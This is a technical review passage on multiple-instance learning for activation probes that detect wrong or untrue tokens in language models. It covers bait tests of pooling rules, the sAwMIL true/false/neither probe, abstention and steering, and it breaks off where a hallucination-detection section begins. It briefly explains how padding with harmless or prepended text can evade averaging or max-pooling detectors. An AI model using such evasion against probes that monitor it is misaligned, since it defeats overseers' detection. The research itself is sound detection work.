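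The last row of the table is easy to mistake for the first. Suppose activations have two entries and the probe's weights are 1 and −1. The instance $(3, 0)$ scores 3 and the instance $(0, 5)$ scores −5, so the maximum of the scores is 3. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives $(3, 5)$, which scores −2. Non-negative weights would keep this score from falling below the maximum of the scores, but the probe could then no longer treat a high value in any entry as evidence that a token is harmless.

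The property matters most when somebody wants to evade detection. Raff and Holt point to "good word" attacks, in which the attacker adds harmless content to a malicious file or message until a detector passes it. Such attacks have worked on commercial antivirus software. A detector that averages is inherently vulnerable to them, because the added content dilutes the malicious content.

For a probe, the guarantee holds for activations but only partly for text. Adding text at the end cannot lower the maximum because it does not change earlier activations, but adding it at the beginning can change every activation after it, which can lower the maximum.

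### Raff and Holt's tests

Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model actually uses a forbidden rule. Raff and Holt built artificial data sets that encourage a model to use one. They call these data sets algorithmic unit tests, after the small programs that check one property of a piece of software.

In their test of the standard assumption, every instance is a list of 16 random numbers, of one of three kinds:

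| Kind of instance | Mean and variance of its numbers | Training bags | Test bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 and 1 | All | All |
| Positive | 1 and 1, or 0 and 3 | Positive bags, one to four each | The same |
| Bait | −10 and 0.1 | Every negative bag, one each | Every positive bag, one each |

Two rules separate the training bags. The first labels a bag positive if it contains a positive instance, and the second if it contains no bait. The second is easier to learn because the bait values, near −10, are unlike anything else in the data, but it treats an absence as evidence for a positive label, which the multiple-instance assumption forbids. In the test bags, the bait appears in the positive class instead of the negative one, so the first rule still works but the second gets every bag wrong.

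A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 on the test bags. A test score far below chance means that the model learned the bait. Raff and Holt trained the neural networks on 100,000 bags and tested them on 10,000. Support vector machines take much longer to train, so they trained those on at most 1,000 bags.

| Model | How it combines instances | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
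|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Maximum of scores | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Maximum of scores | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | Vectors, then a free final layer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | Weighted average of vectors, then a classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Attention between instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL | Graph network over instances | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | Attention-like memory | 0.495 | 0.488 |
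| mi-SVM | Relabelled instances | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MI-SVM | One witness per bag | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Set kernel | Average vector | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SIL | Copied labels | 1.000 | 0.998 |

mi-Net and MI-Net are different models, and only mi-Net takes the maximum of instance scores. It cannot exploit the bait, because a low-scoring instance does not affect the maximum.

Raff and Holt report that all five of the popular deep models they examined failed (MI-Net to the Hopfield network in the table), but by their own criterion only four did. The Hopfield network scored 0.495 in training, so it never learned the task, with or without the bait. The other four clearly failed, since a score of 0.000 means that every negative test bag ranked above every positive one.

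The bait was perfectly reliable in training and far easier to spot than the real signal. The test therefore shows that these models will learn a forbidden rule when it is the easiest one available, but not how often they do so on ordinary data, where such a clean signal may not exist.

### Why passing proves little

SIL doesn't use the bag structure in training, yet it passed, probably because of how it classifies new bags. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) describes the common method, which is to copy each bag's label to its instances, train on those labels, and then take the maximum or average of the instance scores. SIL would learn, correctly, that bait instances are strongly negative. At test time the bait appears in positive bags, where its very low scores don't affect the maximum. They would have sharply lowered an average, so SIL's 0.998 suggests that Raff and Holt's version used the maximum. Its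 accuracy was only 76.6%, because a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good threshold.

Raff and Holt conclude that their tests are "not certificates of correctness". Each test checks for only one way of violating the assumption, and a model may pass by luck or for reasons unrelated to the assumption. Two further tests, for rules that require two kinds of instance, show how unstable a pass can be.

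The second test keeps the bait and makes a bag positive only if it contains both of two kinds of instance, while every negative bag contains one of them. Attention pooling scored 1.000, even though it had failed the simpler test completely. Raff and Holt still count attention pooling as invalid for both the standard assumption and the threshold rule, because the first is a special case of the second. The third test has no bait. Negative bags hold one or two instances of a single kind in training and 35 to 40 in testing, so a model that only counts instances will fail. Attention pooling scored 0.477 and SIL 0.180, while TransMIL, which had failed the other two tests, scored 1.000.

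The cutoff at 0.5 is also too sharp. mi-Net's 0.496 on the third test counts as a failure and CausalMIL's 0.500 on the second counts as a pass, but with 10,000 test bags, neither score differs measurably from guessing. Both models were designed for the standard assumption, so their results on rules with two kinds of instance are little evidence of whether they work as designed.

### Repeating the test on tissue slides

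Liu and colleagues planted similar bait in real data. They took slides from Camelyon16, a collection used to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and made 20% of the patches in normal training slides greener. In the test set, they did this to the tumour slides instead. Every model reached an AUROC of 1.00 in training. The table sets their test scores beside scores on the unaltered slides:

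| Model | Unaltered slides | Slides with bait |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.805 | 0.007 |
| TransMIL | 0.835 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctive MIL | 0.812 | 0.000 |
| mi-Net | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| CausalMIL | 0.809 | 0.808 |
| FocusMIL (their own, using the maximum) | 0.871 | 0.868 |

The bait barely affected the three models based on the maximum. Of the eight models that use attention, six scored 0.010 or less. The other two scored 0.354 and 0.377, but their margins of error are so wide that they may not have failed.

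The most informative case is Conjunctive MIL, which scores each instance before taking a weighted sum and which Jang and Kwon found best at labelling single instances. In *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, Dhrubo, Alam, Raff, Holt and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to an unconstrained nonlinear layer after pooling. Conjunctive MIL has no such layer and still failed, so the layer can't explain every failure. A weighted sum can cause the failure by itself, because one instance with a very negative score can outweigh a witness.

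Dhrubo and colleagues also propose a model that learns several "concept" vectors. It finds the best match for each concept among the bag's instances and uses the weakest of these matches as the bag's score. Adding an instance cannot make any concept's best match worse, so it cannot lower the score. However, their pseudocode takes the minimum over instances, so adding an instance could lower the score. They report test AUROCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915 on Raff and Holt's three tests, making it the only model with good results on all three.

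Max pooling has a weakness that the bait tests do not check for. Liu and colleagues prove that it cannot use a signal found only in negative bags, but it can use one found only in positive bags. For example, it can use the obscurity of a subject if only answers with errors have obscure subjects.

### When breaking the rule helps

Dhrubo and colleagues concede that models that break the rule may sometimes be better, and their own results include examples. Attention pooling had a higher AUROC than mi-Net on seven of eight older benchmarks, and an attention model called DSMIL beat their new model on four of six sets of medical images. They think such scores are inflated by signals that would not be reliable outside the laboratory.

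Evidence from new hospitals only partly supports them. Liu and colleagues trained models on Camelyon17 slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two others. Attention pooling scored 0.788, while mi-Net and CausalMIL, which obey the assumption, scored 0.507 and 0.510. Liu and colleagues attribute these low scores to memorisation. FocusMIL, which combines max pooling with a penalty on how much detail the network can retain about each patch, scored highest at 0.872. So max pooling can generalise well, but a model that obeys the assumption can still overfit.

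Labels may also follow a rule only approximately. If reviewers mark an answer as faulty when at least 10% of its claims are wrong, a long answer with one error should not count as faulty. A pooling operator that gives a single error less weight in longer answers may then match the reviewers' labels better.

Even when the assumption holds exactly, the scores are uncertain, and this changes how best to combine them. Let $s_i$ be the logarithm of how many times likelier the activation $x_i$ is for a wrong token than for a harmless one. Harvey and colleagues derive the best possible classifier for artificial bags in which each positive bag contains a short run of positive instances at a random position. When the run is a single instance, their formula reduces to

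$$\frac{P(X \mid Y = 1)}{P(X \mid Y = 0)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}$$

The logarithm of the right side is log-mean-exp. If half of all bags are positive, a bag with one score of 4 and nine of −2 has an 85% chance of being positive. With 99 scores of −2 instead of nine, the chance falls to 40%, because a hundred harmless tokens are more likely than ten to produce a high score by accident. Log-mean-exp is therefore exactly right here, even though it violates monotonicity.

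This depends on long and short texts being equally likely to contain an error. If each token instead has the same small chance $\rho$ of being wrong, longer texts tend to contain more errors, and the odds of a positive label are roughly $\rho\sum_i e^{s_i}$ when that value is small. The log-odds are then log-sum-exp plus a constant, which never falls as the text grows. Which of the two is better depends on how error rates vary with length in the texts the probe will be used on.

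Evidence can also be spread over several instances. In Harvey and colleagues' main experiment, bags have 15 to 45 instances, and three neighbouring instances in each positive bag are slightly shifted in one of 768 features. Each is ambiguous alone, but together they are more convincing. Maximum, mean and attention pooling all stayed at least 0.04 below the best possible AUROC, even with 10,000 training bags. TransMIL, which lets instances interact, stayed at least 0.03 below. Harvey and colleagues could get TransMIL close to the optimum by setting its parameters by hand, so training was the main obstacle. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) reports that the plain mean works well on brain scans, where each slice holds only a subtle sign but a dozen or more slices may show it. An error that leaves traces in most later activations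 would produce similar bags.

### Probes on activations

Many probes pool activations in ways that let an added token turn a positive classification negative. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pools a frozen model's activations over the tokens in each layer, then over the layers, and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The simplest version takes the mean or the maximum of each entry. Because the classifier's weights can be positive or negative, an added token can reverse a positive classification with either method.

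A second version uses an attention gate whose weights are proportional to $e^{t_i}$, with $t_i = \tanh(w^\top x_i)$. Because $t_i$ lies between −1 and 1, no token can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Within one layer, a single token among a hundred can then receive at most

$$\frac{e}{e + 99e^{-1}} \approx 7\%$$

of the weight. In the worked example with 99 harmless tokens, the pooled score could not exceed about −1.6, however well the gate was trained. The gate of Ilse and colleagues has no such limit, because it multiplies the $\tanh$ outputs by a vector $u$ of any size. A third version of the probe, with full self-attention, did best at detecting toxic prompts, but it also has about 350 times as many parameters as the gate, so the gain may not come from the way it pools.

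The bait tests by Raff and Holt and by Dhrubo and colleagues used artificial vectors, and those by Liu and colleagues used tissue slides. None used activations. Such a test would be easy to run by adding a fixed harmless sentence to every error-free answer in the training set, then moving it to the faulty answers in the test set. If the sentence comes at the end of an answer, it cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens, so a probe that takes the maximum of token scores should pass. If it comes at the beginning, it may change every later activation. The probe could then learn to give high scores to tokens without that change, and it would fail the test even though its pooling obeys the standard assumption.

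## Probing for true, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted Bunescu and Mooney's balanced method, sbMIL, to activations and called the result sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). Each bag is one short statement, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia." The instances are the activations at the statement's tokens. The probe classifies each statement as true, false or neither. They first released the work in mid-2025 and last revised it in October 2026.

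Earlier truth probes mostly separate two classes and read only the last token. The mean-difference probe of Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark averages the last-token activations of true statements, does the same for false ones, and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

It scores a new statement along $\theta$, after correcting for how much activations vary in each direction. TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, adds a second direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. It fits the truth direction by least squares and the polarity direction by logistic regression, then runs another logistic regression on the two resulting scores.

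According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, probes like these rely on three flawed assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, that human labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token holds the signal.

### The statements

They tested these assumptions on 16 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, all released in 2024. The models have about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Seven are default versions and nine are tuned for chat or instructions. The statements come from three data sets:

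| Data set | Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | GeoNames | 7,252 | "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia." |
| Medical indications | DrugBank | 6,903 | "Guaifenesin is not indicated for the treatment of coughs." |
| Word definitions | WordsAPI | 8,500 | "Shouter is a type of a communicator." |

The first and third examples are true and the second is false. Statements in the "neither" class are about things that do not exist, such as the city of Staakess in the country of Soldovadago. A program generated the names by learning which groups of letters tend to follow one another in real names. The researchers then removed any names of places, drugs and diseases that they found in use. For example, they searched the web for each city and dropped any name within a letter or two of a real city's, which left 219 cities.

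About 55% of the statements were for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing. All statements about the same pair, such as Riga and Latvia, went into the same set, so no statement in the training set had its negation in the test set.

### Is there one axis or more?

Two-class probes were bad at identifying statements that are neither true nor false, even when Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave each probe a middle band and counted scores inside it as "neither". They added the band because such statements might be expected to fall in the middle if truth and falsehood are the two ends of one axis. On city statements in Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe classified 90% of the true statements as true and 1% as false. But it also classified 66% of the statements about invented cities as true and another 17% as false. On the same data, sAwMIL classified 100% of the statements about invented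 cities correctly, to the nearest percent.

The comparison is uneven, because sAwMIL was trained on statements labelled "neither" and the two-class probes were not. Training a two-class probe doesn't push unfamiliar statements towards the middle of its scale. The two-class probes' failure shows that adding a middle band doesn't turn them into good three-class probes, but it isn't evidence that truth and falsehood lie on different axes.

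The other evidence comes from the probes' directions. sAwMIL contains one probe for true against everything else and another for false against everything else, each with its own weight vector. Exactly opposite vectors would have a cosine similarity of −1 and span a single dimension, but the researchers found that these two are less opposed. The effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, averaged 1.93 out of a possible 2 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for an ordinary three-class support vector machine trained on last tokens.

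But the presence of a third class can produce this result by itself. Put the average true activation at $(1, 0)$, the average false one at $(-1, 0)$ and the average "neither" one at $(0, h)$. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites on the horizontal axis, whatever the value of $h$. The simplest direction for "true against the rest" runs from the midpoint of the other two averages to the true one:

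$$w_{\text{true}} = \left(\tfrac{3}{2},\, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{false}} = \left(-\tfrac{3}{2},\, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \qquad \cos = \frac{h^2 - 9}{h^2 + 9}$$

The cosine is −1 only when $h = 0$. When the three classes are equally far apart, $h = \sqrt{3}$, the cosine is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. By the usual entropy-based definition, two vectors of equal length at that angle have an effective rank of 1.93, the same as sAwMIL's average. We would therefore expect the reported figure if truth and falsehood were perfect opposites and all three classes were equally far apart. Other arrangements are also compatible with it, so it cannot settle the question.

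The results support the claim of a third signal. sAwMIL correctly classified between 94% and 100% of the "neither" statements in each of the 48 combinations of model and data set. No linear probe could separate these statements from both true and false ones if they lay between the two on a single line, so "neither" must differ from true and false in a direction other than the one that separates true from false.

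It is less clear what that direction represents. Every "neither" statement contains invented names and no other statement does, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names. The data sets contain no statements that use only familiar words but lack a settled truth value, such as "The bridge is beautiful." Some readers would also call the statement about Staakess false, since there is no such city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented entities need further validation as stand-ins for what a model does not know.

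### Whose labels?

The second assumption is that a statement's human label matches what the model has learned. If a model has never encountered the uses of an obscure drug, a true statement about them is "true" in the database but "neither" for the model. A probe trained to label it true has to learn something other than the model's knowledge, such as which drug names sound as if they go with which diseases.

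This is plausible, but sAwMIL still trains on the database's labels. The invented names provide clear cases of ignorance, but statements about real things are labelled "true" or "false" even when the model doesn't know which they are. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reduced the problem by dropping drugs and diseases whose names never appear in a large collection of word frequencies. They also let the probe abstain.

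Averaged over the 16 models, sAwMIL's score on a three-class version of MCC was 0.96 for statements about cities and 0.79 for medical statements. These scores look consistent with the premise, since we would expect such a gap if the models had learned more geography than pharmacology.

But faulty labels would have the same effect. To list the diseases that each drug treats, the researchers took the first sentence of its database entry and kept only the terms that two programs both recognised as diseases. In the entry for lepirudin, only one program recognised "coronary syndromes", so they left the term off the list. To make a false statement, they drew a disease at random, excluding only those that shared a word with the drug's list. In principle, they could have drawn a disease that the drug does treat and labelled the statement false.

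Testing the premise properly would require a measure of what a model has learned that does not depend on the probe. The researchers tried asking the models directly, presenting each statement as a multiple-choice question, but the answers were unreliable. The best model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, reached an MCC of 0.82 on cities, 0.52 on medical statements and 0.35 on words. Small changes in the instructions' wording sometimes changed the scores considerably, and the default Mistral model almost never picked a valid option. When a probe and a label disagree, the model, the label or the probe could be wrong, and these experiments cannot show which.

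### Where the claim is completed

The third premise is that the signal does not have to be at the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad split each statement into the part before the claim is complete, "The city of Riga is in", and the part that completes it, "Latvia." Nothing is true or false before "Latvia", so when the last-token probes confidently classified words such as "of", their outputs must have reflected something other than truth or falsity.

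sAwMIL's own results count against a strong version of this premise. The researchers scored sAwMIL once on all the tokens of each statement and once on the last token alone, and the two scores differed by at most 0.01 for every model and data set. In these short statements, the last token alone works about as well as all the tokens for detecting whether the claim is true.

There is still a good reason to train on every token, even if the last one contains all the necessary information. Running text has no markers showing where each claim ends, so we can't tell which tokens a last-token probe should read. A probe that abstains until a claim is complete could run over the whole text.

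### How sAwMIL is trained

Training has the same three stages as sbMIL, with one addition. For the "true" probe, the positive bags are the true statements, and the negative bags are the false and "neither" statements.

1. Fit the sparse-bag machine, sMIL, which asks the $n$ tokens of a positive bag to average at least $(2-n)/n$.
2. Score all the tokens from all the positive bags and find the threshold $q$ that a share $\eta$ of them reach, which is the $1-\eta$ quantile of the scores. Label a token +1 if it reaches $q$ and also belongs to the part that completes the claim. Label every other token −1.
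3. Forget the bags and fit an ordinary support vector machine to the labelled tokens.

The addition is the second condition in step 2. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad express it as a mask, a list $m$ with a 1 for each token that may be positive and a 0 for each that may not:

$$\tilde{y}_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_j \geq q \text{ and } m_j = 1 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ from the first stage. Because $q$ is computed from all the tokens, including those the mask excludes, the share that ends up positive can be smaller than $\eta$.

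Take the statement about Riga, with one token per word for simplicity. It has eight tokens, so the first stage asks for an average score of at least $(2-8)/8 = -0.75$. Suppose the scores come out as follows and $q$ is −0.45:

| Token | Score | Reaches $q$? | Mask | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.3 | No | 0 | −1 |
| city | −1.1 | No | 0 | −1 |
| of | −1.2 | No | 0 | −1 |
| Riga | −0.4 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
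| is | −0.9 | No | 0 | −1 |
| in | −0.5 | No | 0 | −1 |
| Latvia | 0.1 | Yes | 1 | +1 |
| . | −0.2 | Yes | 1 | +1 |

The average is −0.69, so the bag needs no slack. The mask prevents "Riga" from getting the positive label that plain sbMIL would have given it. Plain sbMIL might do this if the true statements mention well-known cities more often than the rest of the training data does, and the final machine would then learn to treat a well-known city as a sign of truth.

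The procedure then runs twice more, once with the false statements as the positive bags and once with the "neither" statements. In both runs the Riga statement is a negative bag, so all of its eight tokens get the label −1. The activation at "Latvia" is therefore a positive example for one probe and a negative example for the other two.

Making "true" the positive class, which would break the standard assumption for whole documents, is harmless here because each statement makes a single claim.

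A softmax function combines the three probes' scores. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives three probabilities that add up to 1. If the Riga statement scores 2.0 for true, −1.0 for false and −1.5 for neither, the probabilities are 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028.

### When the probe abstains

sAwMIL does not simply pick the most probable class. It uses conformal prediction, a method that compares each new case with labelled cases kept out of training and returns a set of plausible labels. For each candidate label $y$, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compute a nonconformity score, which is high when the probabilities do not fit that label:

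$$\frac{1 - \left(p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i\right)}{2}$$

For the Riga statement this gives 0.06 for true, 0.94 for false and 0.95 for neither. The method then compares each score with those of the calibration statements, computed with their correct labels. If $k$ of the $N$ calibration statements score at least as high, the label's p-value is

$$\psi_y = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

and the label enters the set if this is above $\alpha = 0.1$. The city data have 1,398 calibration statements. If 700 of them score 0.06 or more, "true" has a p-value of 0.50 and enters the set. If only 20 score 0.94 or more, "false" has a p-value of 0.015 and stays out, and so does "neither". The set contains only "true", so that is the verdict. The probe abstains when the set is empty or has more than one label.

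The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time if the new statement and the calibration statements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. This is roughly true for a random split of one data set, but not when a probe is calibrated on statements about cities and then applied to statements about drugs. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for unfamiliar kinds of text, where it would be most useful.

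The 90% is also an average over all statements and may not hold for each class. On the city data, sAwMIL almost never abstained on invented names, but it abstained on 13% of the true statements and 13% of the false ones, averaged over the models. The "correct label" is the database's label, so the guarantee does not cover what the model has learned.

sAwMIL abstained less often on word definitions than on cities, although it made far more errors there, so the figures do not support reading an abstention as a sign that the model doesn't know. On cities, it abstained on 13% of true statements and called about 1% of them false. On word definitions, it abstained on only 4% of true statements and called 10% of them false.

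This reversal follows from the method. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about a tenth of correct labels fail to enter the set, however good the probe is. Errors can account for nearly all of these failures if the probe is wrong on a tenth of statements, but if it is almost never wrong, nearly all of them have to come from statements it would have classified correctly. Suppose the probe gives a statement about a city a probability of 0.6 for "true" and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two labels. The nonconformity score for "true" is 0.35, which may still be higher than the scores of 90% of the calibration statements. The set is then empty and the probe abstains. A smaller $\alpha$ on the easier data would avoid many of these abstentions.

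### The scores

The table compares sAwMIL with its closest rival, an ordinary support vector machine trained on last tokens. Both consist of three one-against-rest probes and were trained with the same labels, including "neither", but the support vector machine never abstains. The figures are MCCs averaged over the models. In the first three columns, the probes were tested on the same data set they were trained on, and in the last three, they were tested on the other two.

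| Probe | Cities | Medical | Words | Trained on cities, tested elsewhere | Trained on medical, tested elsewhere | Trained on words, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine, last token | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ordinary machine, whole statement | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| sAwMIL, abstentions left out | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
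| sAwMIL, every statement counted | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The two-class probes did worse on the last token. Mean difference, TTPD and a third method based on principal components averaged around 0.7 on cities, 0.6 on medical statements and 0.4 on words. On new data sets, mean difference scored between 0.21 and 0.43 and TTPD between 0.36 and 0.62. These scores include the "neither" statements, which the two-class probes were not trained on.

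How well sAwMIL transfers depends heavily on the pair of data sets. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained it on word definitions and tested it on cities, it scored 0.90, higher than when it was both trained and tested on medical statements. When trained on cities and tested on word definitions, it scored 0.63. They attribute the difference to the variety of the word data, and suggest that a probe trained on cities may overfit to that narrow subject. The average transfer score was also higher for chat models (0.77) than for default models (0.68).

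The transfer scores are somewhat inflated for every probe, because the researchers report the best layer for each combination. For probes trained on cities with Llama-3-8B, the best layer was 35% of the way through the model for testing on medical statements and 26% for testing on words. Someone applying the probe to a new subject without labels would have to choose a layer without knowing which one works best.

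### What multiple-instance learning contributed

In the comparison that most favours it, sAwMIL scores 0.82, 0.88 and 0.86 on new data sets, while the ordinary machine scores 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77. But those sAwMIL scores leave out the statements on which it abstained, while the ordinary machine had to classify every statement. Any classifier scores higher if it can skip the cases it finds hardest. When every statement is counted, sAwMIL leads by 0.02 to 0.04 on new data sets, with standard errors of about 0.02 on the ordinary machine's averages. On the data sets used for training, the ordinary machine leads by 0.01 to 0.03.

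Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that sAwMIL beat the ordinary machine in 46 of 48 combinations of model and data set, and conclude that training on all the tokens helps. But in their detailed results for the last token, the ordinary machine scored higher on word definitions for nine of the 16 models, even though sAwMIL's scores there appear to leave out abstentions.

On whole statements, sAwMIL wins every comparison by a wide margin. The ordinary machine falls from 0.97 to 0.49 on cities because it was trained only on final tokens, while this test scored every token and took the class with the highest score anywhere in the statement. Its "true" probe was not trained on activations at "of", for example, so it had not learned to give them low scores. One stray high score is enough to decide the class, for the same reason that false alarms accumulate in long bags.

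sAwMIL avoids this because its training includes the earlier tokens, with the label −1. An ordinary machine could have the same advantage without any multiple-instance learning: label the last token of a true statement +1, label everything before "Latvia" −1, and train as usual. This would be the natural control, and the study does not include it. Nor does it report what happens without the mask or with different values of $\eta$, so its results cannot show how much each part of the method contributes.

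The mask makes the question more pressing because it adds information that a bag label lacks. In the Riga statement, the mask narrows the tokens that might be positive from eight to two. Both are reasonable positives, since the claim is complete at each of them. This leaves little for the sparse-bag machine to search, and labelling all the unmasked tokens +1 would probably work almost as well. The search matters more when the part that completes the claim is long, such as a disease name that spans several tokens.

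The mask also affects how we should read sAwMIL's token scores. On a handful of example statements in Llama-3-8B, the researchers show that sAwMIL responds at the completed claim and not before it, unlike the mean-difference probe. However, the final machine was trained with every token before the completed claim labelled −1, in every statement. Its lack of response to those earlier tokens shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model represents truth only from the completed claim onward. This is clearest for the "neither" probe. The name "Staakess" is presumably a strong clue as soon as it appears, yet the mask makes it a negative training example.

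In this study the completed part was easy to find because every statement follows a template with the country, disease or definition at the end. For the reviewed answers about bridges, someone would have to mark where each claim is completed. The mask is needed only in training, so a trained probe could run over unmarked text. But the main tests used isolated statements with one claim each, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say it is unclear how the probe behaves on statements with several facts.

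### Steering the model

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies truth. To test whether a direction affects what a model writes, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad changed activations along it. They stopped the model just before the claim was complete, after "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at the last token:

$$\tilde{h} = h \pm \alpha\,\theta$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the dose, set to one or three standard deviations of the probe's scores on the calibration data. They then measured how much the shift changed the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", and of a random continuation with the same number of tokens.

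The control is necessary because a large shift can change the probability of everything. Suppose a positive shift changes the log-probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and that of the control by +0.2, and a negative shift changes them by −0.4 and −0.3. The effect specific to the correct answer is the difference between the two ranges:

$$\beta_3 = (0.5 + 0.4) - (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4$$

To compare models, they divided this effect by the spread of the data around the fitted averages, took the absolute value, and pooled the results over the 48 combinations. At the higher dose the results were:

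| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Ordinary machine, "true" | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

All four directions affect the output, and mean difference clearly has the weakest effect. The order of the other three is less certain, because the intervals for sAwMIL and TTPD overlap almost entirely and those for sAwMIL and the ordinary machine overlap a little. TTPD is trained on last tokens with two classes, without bags or "neither" labels, so finding a direction that can steer a model requires none of sAwMIL's additions.

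The measure can also overstate how well a direction captures truth. It takes the absolute value, so a push towards "true" that makes the correct answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. A random continuation is also a weak control. A direction that made every country more likely after "is in" would favour "Latvia" over an unrelated word, even if it had nothing to do with truth. Using a wrong country, such as Estonia, as the control would rule this out.

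### Changing what counts as true

The "true" probe counts "neither" statements as negatives, but one could also leave them out or group them with the true statements as "not known to be false". If a model had a firm boundary around the statements it treats as true, this choice should make little difference to how the statement about Riga is classified.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this idea into a test called P-StaT, for perturbation stability of truth. It uses two classes, True and Not True. At first the True class contains only true statements. A perturbation then changes the definition so that some of the "neither" statements also count as true. The test compares which statements are judged true before and after the change. A statement judged true before but not after is an epistemic retraction.

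Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 statements about real cities as true. The researcher moves the statements about invented cities into the True class and refits the boundary, and 100 of the original 1,000 now fall on the other side. Those 100 are retractions, although nothing about the real cities or their labels has changed. The layer stays fixed, so the difference cannot come from a change of layer. The researcher can also apply the same change of definition in a behavioural test of the model, and compare the stability of its activations with that of its answers.

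The study links stability to how familiar the material is to the model, which fits with the doubts about invented names. If sAwMIL's third class is partly a class of unfamiliar names, moving it across the boundary changes what the probe learns about familiarity as well as about truth.

Some movement is unavoidable, however, and need not mean that the model's representation is unstable. In the earlier example with three equally distant classes, the direction for "true against the rest" is $(1.5, -0.87)$. If the "neither" statements are grouped with the true ones, the direction from the false average to the midpoint of the other two averages is $(1.5, 0.87)$. The boundary turns by 60 degrees, although the activations are the same. The average true and false statements stay on their own sides, but individual statements near the boundary can cross it. Counting retractions is therefore most informative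 when comparing different kinds of "neither" statement, with the same number of each kind regrouped.

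## Detecting hallucination from answer-level labels

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote their statements from templates, so they knew which words completed each claim. A hallucination detector has to learn from a language model's own answers to questions, usually with only one label for each whole answer.

### Wrong answers as positive bags

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 frameworks for the term. They count every error a model makes, including biased answers and failures of common sense. Niu and colleagues count only unfaithful or fabricated content. Both groups label most answers by comparing them with a known correct one, so in practice a hallucination is usually an answer that doesn't match the correct one.

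Most research on hallucination detection labels whole answers, though some recent work labels entities, facts or sentences instead (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *OpenHalDet*, their benchmark of 17 data sets, also labels whole answers, because smaller units are hard to define consistently across summaries, computer code and calls to other software.

If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, in the south-east of the country," only "Sydney" makes the answer wrong. Orgad and colleagues call such words exact answer tokens, tokens whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct. An answer is wrong exactly when at least one of these tokens is wrong, which is the standard multiple-instance assumption with wrong answers as the positive class.

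The fit is imperfect because a judge checks only the requested fact. If an answer names the right capital but adds a false founding date, it is labeled "correct", and the false date counts as a certain negative. Fujikawa and Sato make this less likely in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* by asking for a single sentence. Lists also cause difficulty. When a second judge relabeled 3,600 of their test answers, it marked fewer biomedical answers wrong than the first had, mostly because of partly correct lists. Such a list has a witness only if it includes a wrong item, not if it is merely incomplete.

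Most of these judges are language models. Fujikawa and Sato compared theirs, GPT-5 mini, with human labels on 1,853 answers. It missed 4 of the 873 wrong answers and marked 83 of the 980 right ones as wrong. Missing a wrong answer does more harm in multiple-instance learning, because every part of that answer is then labeled correct, including the errors.

Niu and colleagues therefore had the judge recheck the answers it had marked wrong, and discarded those on which its verdict changed. Fujikawa and Sato did the same, which removed between 3% and 25% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions. The discarded answers are probably among the hardest to classify, so scores on the rest may be somewhat inflated.

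### Which token to read

If the exact answer token is the witness, a probe that reads it should do better than one that reads a fixed position. Orgad and colleagues tested this with linear probes, using another language model to find the exact answer in each response. These are some of their AUROC scores:

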